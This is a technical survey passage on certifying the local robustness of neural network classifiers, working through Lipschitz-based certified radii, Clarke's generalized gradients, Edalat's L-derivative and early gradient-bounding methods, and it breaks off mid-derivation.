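# Attack-agnostic local robustness analysis of neural networks using generalized gradients

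## Local robustness and how a bound on the gradient certifies it

Attack-agnostic local robustness analysis determines how far an input to a neural network can move before the network's decision changes, without searching for a specific change that alters it. The need for it arose in image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a network which labels a picture correctly and confidently can label it wrongly, and just as confidently, after a change too small for a person to notice. Other researchers then wrote attacks, programs that search for such changes, and came to measure a network's robustness by how well it withstood them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this ties the measurement to the attack, because a network trained to withstand one attack may still fail against another.

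The alternative is to bound how quickly the network's scores can change anywhere near the input. If they cannot change quickly, no small change to the input can overturn the decision, whichever attack is used to search for one.

### Robustness at a single input

A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one score for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. Its decision is the class $c$ with the highest score. For images, the numbers are pixel values. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 of them, and an ImageNet photograph in the format that Weng and colleagues used has 150,528.

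The network is locally robust at $x$ if its decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of $x$. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the size of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the decision. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) gives an early formal definition of this quantity under the name "pointwise robustness". The quantity is specific to each input, so the same network can have a large value for one image and a tiny value for another.

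Measuring the size of a change $\delta$ requires a norm, which turns the list of coordinate changes into a single number. Three norms are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under $\ell_\infty$, the smallest harmful change tends to be faint and to touch every pixel, while under $\ell_1$ it concentrates on a few pixels, or in the extreme case on one. None of the three is obviously the right measure of whether two pictures look alike, and Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe choosing an adequate metric as an open problem.

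### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Finding the minimal adversarial perturbation exactly means solving an optimization problem that is typically non-convex and intractable, so researchers compute upper or lower bounds on the perturbation's size instead.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change. If the attack finds a harmful change of size 1.5, the smallest one has size 1.5 or less, but how much less is unknown. How close the bound is depends on the quality of the search. On one MNIST network, two attacks that both succeeded on every image needed average Euclidean changes of 1.500 and 4.439. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might succeed within the same distance.

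A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size alters the decision. That size, the certified radius, is a lower bound on the largest radius within which the decision stays the same. A lower bound of zero is always valid but useless, so the aim is a bound as close to the true value as possible. Zhou and colleagues define attack-agnostic robustness measurement as obtaining such a tight lower bound. Weng and colleagues use "attack-agnostic" more loosely, for a score that does not depend on any attack but estimates the lower bound without proving it.

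### Deriving the certified radius

The standard formula comes from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and it needs only first-year calculus and one inequality. Take a rival class $j$ and look at the score difference

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

At the given input $x$, $g_j(x)$ is the margin of class $c$ over class $j$, which is positive because the network scores $c$ higher. Class $j$ can overtake $c$ only if some change $\delta$ brings $g_j(x+\delta)$ down to zero, so we need to bound how fast $g_j$ can fall.

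Suppose the network is continuously differentiable, and fix a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For any $\delta$ of size at most $R$, the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays inside the ball. Adding up the slope along that line (the integral form of the mean value theorem) gives the total change:

$$g_j(x+\delta) - g_j(x) = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle \, dt.$$

Hölder's inequality limits each inner product under the integral. If $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the change and $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$, then

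$$|\langle \nabla g_j(y), \delta\rangle| \le \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p .$$

Now let $L_j$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q$ over all points $y$ in the ball. The whole integral is then at most $L_j \|\delta\|_p$ in absolute value, and therefore

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p .$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than $g_j(x)/L_j$. This has to hold for every rival, and the argument covers only changes that stay inside the ball, so the certified radius is

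$$r = \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}\Big\}.$$

With a margin of 2 and $L = 4$, the radius is 0.5, provided $R$ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two scores may tie, so some statements of the result use a strict inequality.

Weng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming from the start that $g_j$ changes by at most $L_j$ times the change in the input, and they illustrate it with a picture. In one dimension, two lines pass through the point $(x, g_j(x))$ with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$. The graph of $g_j$ must stay inside the double cone between them, and the cone first touches zero at a distance of $g_j(x)/L_j$ from $x$.

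A class other than the runner-up can set the radius. In the example, a second rival with a margin of 3 but $L = 10$ would reduce the radius from 0.5 to 0.3. For the same reason, a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a small $L$, makes this point about ordinary networks, whose margin can be large at the input and still fall to zero within a very short distance.

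### Why the dual norm, and why score differences

The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the norm with exponent $p$. If changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. Using the wrong norm for the gradient can give a false certificate. Suppose an input has two pixels, the margin is 2, and the score difference has constant gradient $(3, -1)$. An adversary who can move each pixel by up to 0.5 lowers the first and raises the second, which reduces the score difference by $3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2$, the whole margin. The dual norm of the gradient is $3 + 1 = 4$, so the formula gives the correct radius, $2/4 = 0.5$. The Euclidean norm of the gradient is about 3.16, which would give a radius of 0.63, even though moving each pixel slightly more than 0.5 is enough to change the classification.

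The formula is exact in this example because the score difference is linear. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound is exact for every linear classifier. For a curved function the bound is usually pessimistic, because $L_j$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, and the slope along the path to the nearest harmful input may be smaller.

The gradient in the formula is that of a difference of two scores, and this matters too. Suppose that brightening an image raises the scores of "cat" and "dog" equally fast. Each score is then steep in that direction, but their difference is flat and the decision is in no danger. Bounding the two scores separately would mean adding their slopes together, since

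$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_q \le \|\nabla f_c(y)\|_q + \|\nabla f_j(y)\|_q ,$$

and the sum can be far larger than the left-hand side. Starting from a single constant for the whole list of scores does not avoid the loss. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the denominator then picks up an extra factor of $2^{1-1/p}$, which is about 1.41 for Euclidean changes and 2 for changes measured by their largest coordinate. Some certifiers therefore keep one constant for each pair of predicted class and rival, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes.

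### The region over which L holds

The local Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the smallest $L$ such that, between any two points in the region, the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. Any larger number is a Lipschitz bound, which is enough for a certificate. If the region is the whole input space, the constant is called the global Lipschitz constant.

Global constants are convenient because one number serves for every input, but they are often much too large. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that a good classifier makes this worse, because its scores would ideally be almost constant across large regions and change sharply at the boundaries between classes. The global constant would then depend only on the steepness at the boundaries, even for an input far from any of them. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those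 derived from global constants.

How the choice of region works is easiest to see in a ReLU network, the type for which most of the methods in this field exist. Its hidden units output the larger of zero and their input, so each unit is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). The record of which units are on and which are off at a given input is the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient does not change. The whole network is thus a patchwork of linear pieces, and over a ball $L$ is the largest dual norm among the gradients of the pieces that the ball meets. (At the seams, where a unit switches, the ordinary gradient does not exist. The derivation above does not cover such points, and Hein and Andriushchenko avoided them by using a smooth approximation of the ReLU.)

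Take a score difference in one dimension with a single ReLU unit,

$$g(x) = 2 - 4x - 6\max(0,\, x - 0.6),$$

and let the given input be $x = 0$. The margin is 2. The slope has size 4 as long as the unit is off and size 10 once it switches on at 0.6. The score difference reaches zero at 0.5, so that is the minimal adversarial perturbation. Here is what the formula gives for three choices of $R$:

- $R = 0.3$: $L$ is 4 and the ratio is 0.5, but the argument covers nothing beyond 0.3, so the radius is 0.3.
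- $R = 0.5$: $L$ is still 4 and the radius is 0.5, the true value.
- $R = 1$: the ball now includes the steep piece, $L$ jumps to 10, and the radius drops to 0.2.

All three answers are correct lower bounds. The bound can never exceed $R$, and enlarging $R$ can only raise $L$ or leave it unchanged, so the bound is largest where the rising cap $R$ meets the falling ratio. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the maximum over all $R$. They also note that if inputs must stay within limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the steepest gradient need only be taken over the part of the ball within those limits.

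*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a method for bounding local Lipschitz constants, shows the same trade-off on a trained network. The table gives the certified radii for two of its 20 test points.

| $R$ | Point 1 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.011458 | 0.013115 |
| 1/8 | 0.011779 | 0.013482 |
| 1/32 | 0.014472 | 0.016087 |
| 1/64 | 0.015625 | 0.015625 |
| 1/128 | 0.0078125 | 0.0078125 |

In the last two rows, the radius equals $R$ because the cap limits it, while in the rows above the limit comes from the steepness of the network. The best $R$ is 1/64 for the first point and 1/32 for the second, so no single setting is best for every input, but trying several takes only computing time. A crude global constant certifies radii of 0.0029 and 0.0033 for the same two points, about a fifth of the best local result.

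A few papers use a narrower definition of the local Lipschitz constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares the given input $x$ with the other points of the region, but does not compare those points with each other. This is enough for a certificate, which only has to bound how far the score difference can fall from its value at $x$. In the one-dimensional example with $R = 1$, the narrower definition lowers $L$ from 10 to 6.4 and raises the certified radius from 0.2 to about 0.31.

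### An L that is too small and an L that is too large

Computing $L$ is the hard part, and most methods get it somewhat wrong. The direction of the error matters more than its size. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 2, the true $L$ is 4 and a harmful input lies at distance 0.5. A method that gives $L = 8$ certifies a radius of 0.25, which is correct but half as large as it could be. A method that gives $L = 2$ certifies a radius of 1, which wrongly includes the harmful input.

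Zhou and colleagues regard the false negatives caused by underestimating $L$, where the analysis misses a danger, as more serious than the false positives caused by overestimating it. They add that a very loose overestimate is also useless because it raises so many false alarms. An underestimate can still produce a correct certificate by luck, if the network is less steep on the way to the boundary than at its steepest point, but nobody can tell which certificates are correct.

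A method is sound if its $L$ is never below the true one and its radius is never above the minimal adversarial perturbation. It is complete if its bounds come as close to the true value as desired when it runs long enough. Neither property implies the other. A method that reports an enormous $L$ for every network is sound but not complete, and its bounds are too loose to be useful. Taking the largest gradient among randomly chosen points of the ball can approach the true $L$ as the number of points grows, but it is not sound, because stopping early can give an $L$ that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large.

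For the methods that follow, completeness usually means computing $L$ exactly, not finding the minimal adversarial perturbation. Luo and colleagues' statement that exact local Lipschitz constants give exact certified radii is true only of the number the formula returns, which can be smaller than the minimal perturbation. In the one-dimensional example with $R = 1$, the exact constant is 10 and the formula returns 0.2, but the nearest harmful input is at 0.5.

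## Generalized gradients for functions that are not differentiable everywhere, from 1975

The derivation of the certified radius does not cover points where a unit of a ReLU network switches on or off, because the network has no gradient there. In 1975, the mathematician Frank Clarke, working on problems unrelated to neural networks, replaced the gradient at a point with a set of gradients. With this change, the formula for the radius also holds for ReLU networks.

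### What goes wrong at a switching point

The derivative of ReLU at a point $x$ is the limit of

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(x+t) - \text{ReLU}(x)}{t}$$

as $t$ shrinks to zero. At $x = 0$ this quotient equals 1 for every positive $t$ and 0 for every negative $t$, so it has no single limit and ReLU has no derivative there. To the left of zero the derivative is 0, and to the right it is 1.

A certificate covers a whole region, so points where the network is not differentiable matter even though an input taken from real data almost never lands on one. Each unit in the first layer switches along a hyperplane (a straight line, if the network has two inputs), and units in deeper layers switch along bent surfaces. A ball large enough to be useful may meet many of these surfaces. The slope jumps where a path crosses one, and the problem is worse if the path runs inside one. For example, the gradient of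 $g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2$ does not exist anywhere on the line $x_1 = 0$, so the integral that gave the certified radius is undefined along that line.

Rademacher's theorem states that a function which is Lipschitz (has a finite Lipschitz constant) on an open subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$ is differentiable at almost every point of that subset. The points where it is not differentiable form a set of measure zero, which means zero length on a line, zero area in a plane, and so on. The theorem applies to every ReLU network, because each layer can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, which makes the network Lipschitz.

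The Lipschitz condition is weaker than smoothness and stronger than continuity. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with $|x|$, which is Lipschitz although it has no derivative at zero, and $\sqrt{|x|}$, which is continuous but becomes steeper without limit near zero, so no $L$ works there. Without the condition, gradients may not show how much a function changes. The Cantor function, for example, is continuous and has derivative zero at almost every point between 0 and 1, yet it rises from 0 to 1. For a Lipschitz function, a bound on the gradient at almost every point also limits how much the function can change.

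### Clarke's definition

Clarke built a calculus for functions with kinks in *Generalized gradients and applications* (1975), following his 1973 thesis on optimal control. One of the paper's theorems covers functions of the form $\max_u g(x,u)$, the largest of a family of functions. ReLU, the larger of 0 and $x$, is about the simplest example. Zhou and colleagues take most of the facts they need about generalized gradients from Clarke's later book, *Optimization and Nonsmooth Analysis* (1983, reissued by the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics in 1990).

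For a Lipschitz function $f$ on an open subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$, the generalized gradient at $x$ is the set

$$\partial f(x) = \text{co}\Big\{ \lim_{i\to\infty} \nabla f(x_i) \ :\ x_i \to x,\ f \text{ differentiable at each } x_i \Big\}.$$

The generalized gradient at $x$ is defined using sequences of points that approach $x$ and at which the ordinary gradient exists. By Rademacher's theorem, there are always such points near $x$. Along some of these sequences, the gradients converge to a limit. The generalized gradient is the convex hull (written "co") of all such limits, which consists of the limits and all their weighted averages.

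For ReLU at zero, sequences from the left give the limit 0 and sequences from the right give 1. A sequence that keeps jumping from one side to the other has no limit and contributes nothing. The limits are therefore 0 and 1, and

$$\partial\,\text{ReLU}(0) = [0, 1].$$

At a point where the function is continuously differentiable, the set has one element, the ordinary gradient.

There is an equivalent definition that does not mention gradients at nearby points. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, starts from this version and gives the limits of gradients as a simpler characterization for Euclidean spaces. It uses the generalized directional derivative

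$$f^\circ(x; v) = \limsup_{y \to x,\ t \downarrow 0} \frac{f(y + tv) - f(y)}{t},$$

the steepest rate of increase in direction $v$ that persists arbitrarily close to $x$. The generalized gradient is then the set of all $\zeta$ with $\langle \zeta, v\rangle \le f^\circ(x;v)$ for every $v$. The lecture notes *Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2017) point out how this differs from a classical directional derivative: the quotients no longer need to have a limit, only accumulation points, and the Lipschitz condition supplies those. For ReLU at zero, $f^\circ(0;1) = 1$ and $f^\circ(0;-1) = 0$, which means $\zeta \le 1$ and $-\zeta \le 0$. This is the interval $[0,1]$ again. (A reader who looks the formula up in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Clarke generalized derivative* will find a lower limit where the upper one belongs. With the lower limit, the set for ReLU at zero would be empty.)

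Zhou and colleagues also give a geometric picture. The lines $\lambda x$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are exactly those that pass through the kink of ReLU and never rise above its graph. The subdifferential, an older notion from convex analysis, is defined using such lines, and it agrees with Clarke's definition for ReLU because ReLU is convex. For $-\text{ReLU}$, no line through the kink stays below the graph, so the subdifferential there is empty, while Clarke's definition gives $[-1, 0]$. Networks add ReLUs with weights of both signs, so they are generally neither convex nor smooth. Clarke's definition covers convex functions, smooth functions, and mixtures of the two.

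### The mean value theorem for Lipschitz functions

The one-dimensional score difference $g(x) = 2 - 4x - 6\max(0, x - 0.6)$ from the discussion of regions shows why the definition needs the convex hull. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, $g$ falls from 2 to $-4.4$, so its average slope is $-6.4$. If $g$ were differentiable everywhere, the ordinary mean value theorem would give a point where the derivative equals this average. There is no such point, because the derivative takes only the values $-4$ and $-10$. The generalized gradient at the kink does contain $-6.4$, because it is the whole interval $[-10, -4]$ and not just the two limits at its ends.

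This works for every Lipschitz function. The theorem usually bears Lebourg's name, and Clarke's book includes it. *Generalized Lagrange Theorem* (2023) presents it as the Lipschitz version of the classical result. Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz on an open set that contains the straight line from $x$ to $y$. Then some point $u$ strictly between them has an element $\zeta \in \partial f(u)$ with

$$f(y) - f(x) = \langle \zeta,\ y - x \rangle .$$

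The proof follows the schoolbook one, and an appendix to *Geometric and viscosity solutions for the Cauchy Problem of first Order* (2016) carries it out by restricting the function to the line. Subtract the straight chord between the two endpoints:

$$\varphi(t) = f(x + t(y-x)) - f(x) - t\,\big(f(y) - f(x)\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

This function is zero at both ends, so it has a highest or lowest point somewhere in between. Because the function is Lipschitz, its generalized gradient at that point contains zero, just as a smooth function's slope would be zero there. So $f(y) - f(x)$ is one of the generalized slopes of $f$ along the line at that point. Every such slope has the form $\langle \zeta, y-x\rangle$ for some $\zeta$ in the generalized gradient of $f$ there.

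The certified radius now follows for networks with kinks. With $g_j$ as before, let $L_j$ now be the supremum of $\|\zeta\|_q$ over all $\zeta \in \partial g_j(u)$ and all $u$ in the open ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For any change $\delta$ smaller than $R$, the mean value theorem supplies a single $\zeta$, and Hölder's inequality does the rest:

$$g_j(x + \delta) - g_j(x) = \langle \zeta, \delta\rangle \ \ge\ -\|\zeta\|_q \|\delta\|_p \ \ge\ -L_j \|\delta\|_p .$$

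This is the same inequality that gave the radius earlier, but it now holds without assuming the function is smooth. The argument is the same even if the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ crosses seams or runs along one.

Using sets of gradients does not loosen the bound either, because $L_j$ equals the local Lipschitz constant on a ball. No element of a generalized gradient has a dual norm larger than a valid Lipschitz bound, a fact Zhou and colleagues take from Clarke's book, so $L_j$ is at most the local Lipschitz constant. The mean value theorem gives the reverse inequality. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extended this equality to functions with several outputs.

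Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) conclude in *LipBaB* that the weighted averages in the generalized gradient never raise $L$. A norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex hull occurs at one of the points that generate the hull, and here those points are limits of ordinary gradients. A program that computes $L$ for a ReLU network over an open ball can therefore skip the points where the network is not differentiable, as long as it examines every linear piece that the ball meets.

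Generalized gradients at the boundary of a region can overestimate the region's Lipschitz constant. On the closed interval $[-1, 0]$, ReLU is constantly zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the generalized gradient at 0 contains 1, ReLU's slope just outside the interval. A method that takes the maximum over the closed interval therefore gets $L = 1$, an error that can only make a certificate smaller.

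### The chain rule gives only an inclusion

For a small network one can list the linear pieces. For a larger one there are far too many, and the practical way to obtain gradients is to combine the derivatives of the layers by the chain rule. Here the calculus of sets is weaker than the ordinary one. Suppose $f = g \circ h$, where $h = (h_1, \dots, h_m)$ and all the functions are Lipschitz near the relevant points. Clarke's chain rule is

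$$\partial f(x) \subseteq \overline{\text{co}}\Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i \zeta_i \ :\ \zeta_i \in \partial h_i(x),\ \alpha \in \partial g(h(x)) \Big\}.$$

The chain rule for generalized gradients gives a set that contains the generalized gradient of a composite function. To construct it, one takes an element from the generalized gradient of each inner function, weights these elements by the components of an element from the outer function's generalized gradient, and adds them. The set is the closed convex hull of all sums that can be formed this way. For continuously differentiable functions, each generalized gradient has one element and the rule is an equality, but in general the set can be larger than the true generalized gradient.

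Zhou and colleagues give the smallest possible counterexample, a network with one input and two identical hidden units whose outputs it subtracts:

$$N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x).$$

This is zero for every $x$, so its derivative is 0 everywhere. At $x = 0$, though, the chain rule takes one number from $[0,1]$ for the first unit and another from $[0,1]$ for the second and subtracts them, which gives

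$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1, 1].$$

The two units always switch together, so only the combinations $0 - 0$ and $1 - 1$ occur near zero. The chain rule treats the units as independent, so it also admits $1 - 0$ and $0 - 1$. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness, known there as the dependency problem. For an $x$ between 0 and 1, it evaluates $x - x$ as $[-1, 1]$.

The example depends on the minus sign. For $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$, the rule gives $[0,1] + [0,1] = [0,2]$, which is exactly right. This fits the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, adapted from an article by Clarke, which says that the calculus rules become more precise for regular functions, such as smooth or convex ones. A difference of convex functions, unlike a sum, need not be convex.

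This error can make a certified radius smaller than necessary but not incorrect, because the set from the chain rule always contains the true one. Suppose a score difference is $2 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$. It equals 2 everywhere, so no change to the input can overturn the decision. The chain rule at zero gives $L = 1$ instead of 0, and hence a certified radius of 2 (if $R$ is at least that large), although the true radius is unlimited.

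The same is not true of a program that picks one number from each set, as software for training networks does. PyTorch, a widely used package, sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of $2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero. The computed slope can also be too small. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ also equals $x$, but the same convention gives it a slope of 0 at zero. A certificate based on that slope would imply that no change to the input can affect the output. If the program keeps the whole set instead, the chain rule gives $[0,1] + [0,1] = [0,2]$, which contains the correct slope of 1.

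### A network with two inputs and two hidden units

In a network with more than one input, several units can switch at the same point while still being independent of each other. Zhou and colleagues print the weights of a small random network of this kind, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. Rounded to four places, the inputs to its hidden units are

$$z_1 = -0.5323\,x_1 + 0.2982\,x_2 - 0.3763,$$
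$$z_2 = -0.4368\,x_1 + 0.1963\,x_2 - 0.6648,$$

and its first output, the only one of interest here, is

$$N(x) = -0.3885\,\text{ReLU}(z_1) + 0.4448\,\text{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. The two lines cross near $(-4.832, -7.364)$ and divide the plane around that point into four sectors, one for each activation pattern. The gradient of $N$ in a sector is the sum, over the units that are on, of each unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. With only the first unit on, for example, the gradient is $-0.3885 \times (-0.5323,\ 0.2982) = (0.2068,\ -0.1159)$. Zhou and colleagues do not print these gradients, so the following table gives values calculated from their printed weights.

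| Units that are on | Gradient | Sum of absolute values | Share of a small square around the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 48.6% |
| first only | (0.2068, −0.1159) | 0.3227 | 1.4% |
| second only | (−0.1943, 0.0873) | 0.2816 | 1.4% |
| both | (0.0126, −0.0285) | 0.0411 | 48.6% |

The generalized gradient at the crossing is the convex hull of the four gradients. Because the last one is the sum of the two above it, the hull is a parallelogram with the four gradients as its corners. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the local Lipschitz constant is the maximum of the dual norm (the sum of absolute values) over the parallelogram. This maximum occurs at a corner and equals 0.3227.

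$L$ stays at 0.3227 however small the region, because any square around the crossing contains part of all four sectors. For a smooth function, shrinking the region brings $L$ down to the norm of the gradient at the central point. At a switching point, $L$ comes down to the largest norm in the generalized gradient, which may be much larger than the norm of the gradient in most of the neighborhood. In this network, the gradient has a norm of 0.0411 or less in 97% of the area around the crossing. The two units nearly cancel each other when both are on, and the steep pieces are wedges only about five degrees wide where only one unit is on. Overlooking these wedges makes $L$ almost eight times too small, and Zhou and colleagues found three published programs that returned 0.0411 here because of rounding errors.

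The chain rule is exact in this example, although the output weights have opposite signs as they did in the zero network. It takes a number $\lambda_1$ from $[0,1]$ for the first unit and a number $\lambda_2$ from $[0,1]$ for the second, and returns every combination

$$\lambda_1\,(0.2068, -0.1159) + \lambda_2\,(-0.1943, 0.0873).$$

These combinations fill exactly the parallelogram. The two units switch along different lines, so all four on-off patterns occur nearby, whereas the identical units of the zero network produce only two. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule is exact for ReLU networks in general position, which almost all ReLU networks are.

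The output can fall slowly from the crossing even when $L$ there is large. With the same weights, $N$ never changes by more than 0.0411 times the change in input, measured from the crossing itself. The steep wedges are so narrow that a straight path from the crossing can stay inside one only in directions along which $N$ changes slowly. The slope of 0.3227 occurs between two points inside the first wedge, when one input rises and the other falls by the same amount. The correct local Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.3227, but it gives a smaller certificate than necessary for an input exactly at the crossing. The narrower definition of the constant, which compares only the given input with other points, would give 0.0411.

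### Edalat's L-derivative

Clarke's definition starts from gradients at single points and takes limits. Computer scientist Abbas Edalat's L-derivative gives the same set but starts from regions. It comes from domain theory, a branch of mathematics that treats computations as sequences of ever better approximations.

The idea is to enclose all the slopes that a function shows over an open region. Let $O$ be an open set and $b$ a compact convex set of candidate gradients. The pair fits the function $f$ if, for any two points $y$ and $z$ in $O$,

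$$f(y) - f(z) \in \{\langle \beta,\ y - z\rangle : \beta \in b\}.$$

In other words, for any two points of the region, some candidate in $b$ accounts for the change in output between them. The L-derivative of $f$ at $x$ is the intersection of all the sets $b$ that fit $f$ on some open region containing $x$. Smaller regions allow tighter sets, which give more information about the slope at $x$. If no bounded set fits $f on any open region containing $x$, as with $\sqrt{|x|}$ at zero, the L-derivative is the whole space, which gives no information.

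For ReLU, the set $[0,1]$ fits on the region $(-1, 1)$. Shrinking the region to $(-0.001, 0.001)$ does not shrink the set, because slopes of 0 and 1 both still occur there, so the L-derivative at zero is $[0,1]$. At $x = 0.5$, the L-derivative is 1 because the region $(0, 1)$ contains only the slope 1. For the zero network, the set containing only 0 fits on the whole line, so the L-derivative is 0. The spurious interval $[-1, 1]$ appears only when a program calculates the derivative through the chain rule.

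These values agree with the generalized gradients computed above, as they do for every Lipschitz function. Edalat proved that the L-derivative equals Clarke's generalized gradient on finite-dimensional spaces, the case that matters for neural networks, and Peter Hertling later proved it for infinite-dimensional ones. *A Language for Evaluating Derivatives of Functionals Using Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the agreement through directional derivatives. The derivative in a given direction is a closed interval containing the inner product of that direction with every element of the generalized gradient. In the two-unit network, if the first input rises and the second falls at the same rate, the interval at the crossing is $[-0.2816, 0.3227]$, and the larger of the endpoints' absolute values is the local Lipschitz constant.

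Clarke's and Edalat's definitions describe the same set but suggest different ways of computing it. A program based on Clarke's definition would collect gradients at points near $x$, building the set up from the inside. If it stops before it has found the steepest piece, its $L$ is too small. A program based on Edalat's definition encloses the slopes over whole regions and then tightens the enclosure. If it stops early, its $L$ is too large, but the certificate is still correct.

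## Guaranteed bounds on the local gradient, 2013 to 2019

The methods published between 2013 and 2019 overestimated $L$ to keep their certificates correct, and most of the progress was in reducing the overestimate. The faster methods could handle networks with thousands of units, but their bounds became much looser with every added layer.

### Multiplying the constants of the layers

Szegedy and colleagues gave the first such bound in 2013, in the paper that reported the harmful changes to pictures. It uses a rule about composite functions, which Luo and colleagues prove in a few lines. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, then together they stretch distances by at most $L_1 L_2$. ReLU itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so only the weights matter. For a weight matrix $W$, the largest stretching factor is its operator norm $\|W\|$,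 and a network with $H$ layers therefore satisfies

$$L \le \|W^{(H)}\| \cdot \|W^{(H-1)}\| \cdots \|W^{(1)}\| .$$

The product is a global bound.

A two-layer example shows how loose the product of the layers' norms can be as a bound. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. With ReLUs in between and no biases, the network returns every positive input unchanged and turns every negative one into zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each matrix can stretch a change in its input tenfold, so the product of the norms is 100. The second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches, but the norms contain no information about directions. Adding another such pair of layers would leave the network's output unchanged but raise the product to 10,000.

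The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, in the network with two inputs and two hidden units from the discussion of generalized gradients. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the norm of the first weight matrix is the larger of its row sums of absolute values, $0.5323 + 0.2982 = 0.8305$. The norm of the output weights is $0.3885 + 0.4448 = 0.8333$. The product of the two norms, 0.692, is more than twice the true constant of 0.3227. A slope of 0.692 would require the two hidden units to move equally far in opposite directions, because their output weights have opposite signs. But an input change that moves the first unit as far as possible moves the second in the same direction, so their effects on the output partly cancel.

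Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip (2018) reduces this slack by accounting for the ReLUs between layers. It splits the network into pairs of consecutive layers. For each pair, it searches for the on-off setting of the units in between that gives the largest stretch. The two-unit network has only one pair of layers and four settings. Its layer product for Euclidean changes is 0.458, while the longest of the four gradients has length 0.237, which is the exact constant.

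With $n$ units between two layers there are $2^n$ settings, so for wide layers SeqLip relies on a heuristic search, which can miss the worst setting. In the two-unit network, a search that tried only "both off" and "both on" would return 0.031, far below the true value. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes SeqLip's approximate upper bounds as not guaranteed. SeqLip's constant is also global, like the layer product.

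### The first guarantee for an individual input

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko published a theorem that gave the first formal robustness guarantee specific to one input. The formula for the certified radius comes from this theorem. To apply it, they had to bound the steepest gradient in a ball around the input, which they did for Euclidean changes and networks with one hidden layer.

Their hidden units use a smooth version of ReLU,

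$$\sigma_\alpha(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1 + e^{\alpha z}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its derivative rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a unit can be partly on. Let $u_r$ be the input weights of hidden unit $r$, and let $v_r$ be the difference between its output weights for the two classes. The squared length of the gradient of the score difference $g$ is then a sum over all pairs of hidden units:

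$$\|\nabla g(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m} \beta_{rm}\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, y\rangle)\, \sigma'(\langle u_m, y\rangle), \qquad \beta_{rm} = v_r v_m \langle u_r, u_m\rangle .$$

Only the derivatives depend on the point $y$. Inside a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the input to unit $r$ differs from $\langle u_r, x\rangle$ by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. Because $\sigma'$ is increasing, its value lies between

$$s_r^- = \sigma'(\langle u_r, x\rangle - R\|u_r\|_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s_r^+ = \sigma'(\langle u_r, x\rangle + R\|u_r\|_2).$$

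Using the upper values where $\beta_{rm}$ is positive and the lower values where it is negative gives the closed-form bound

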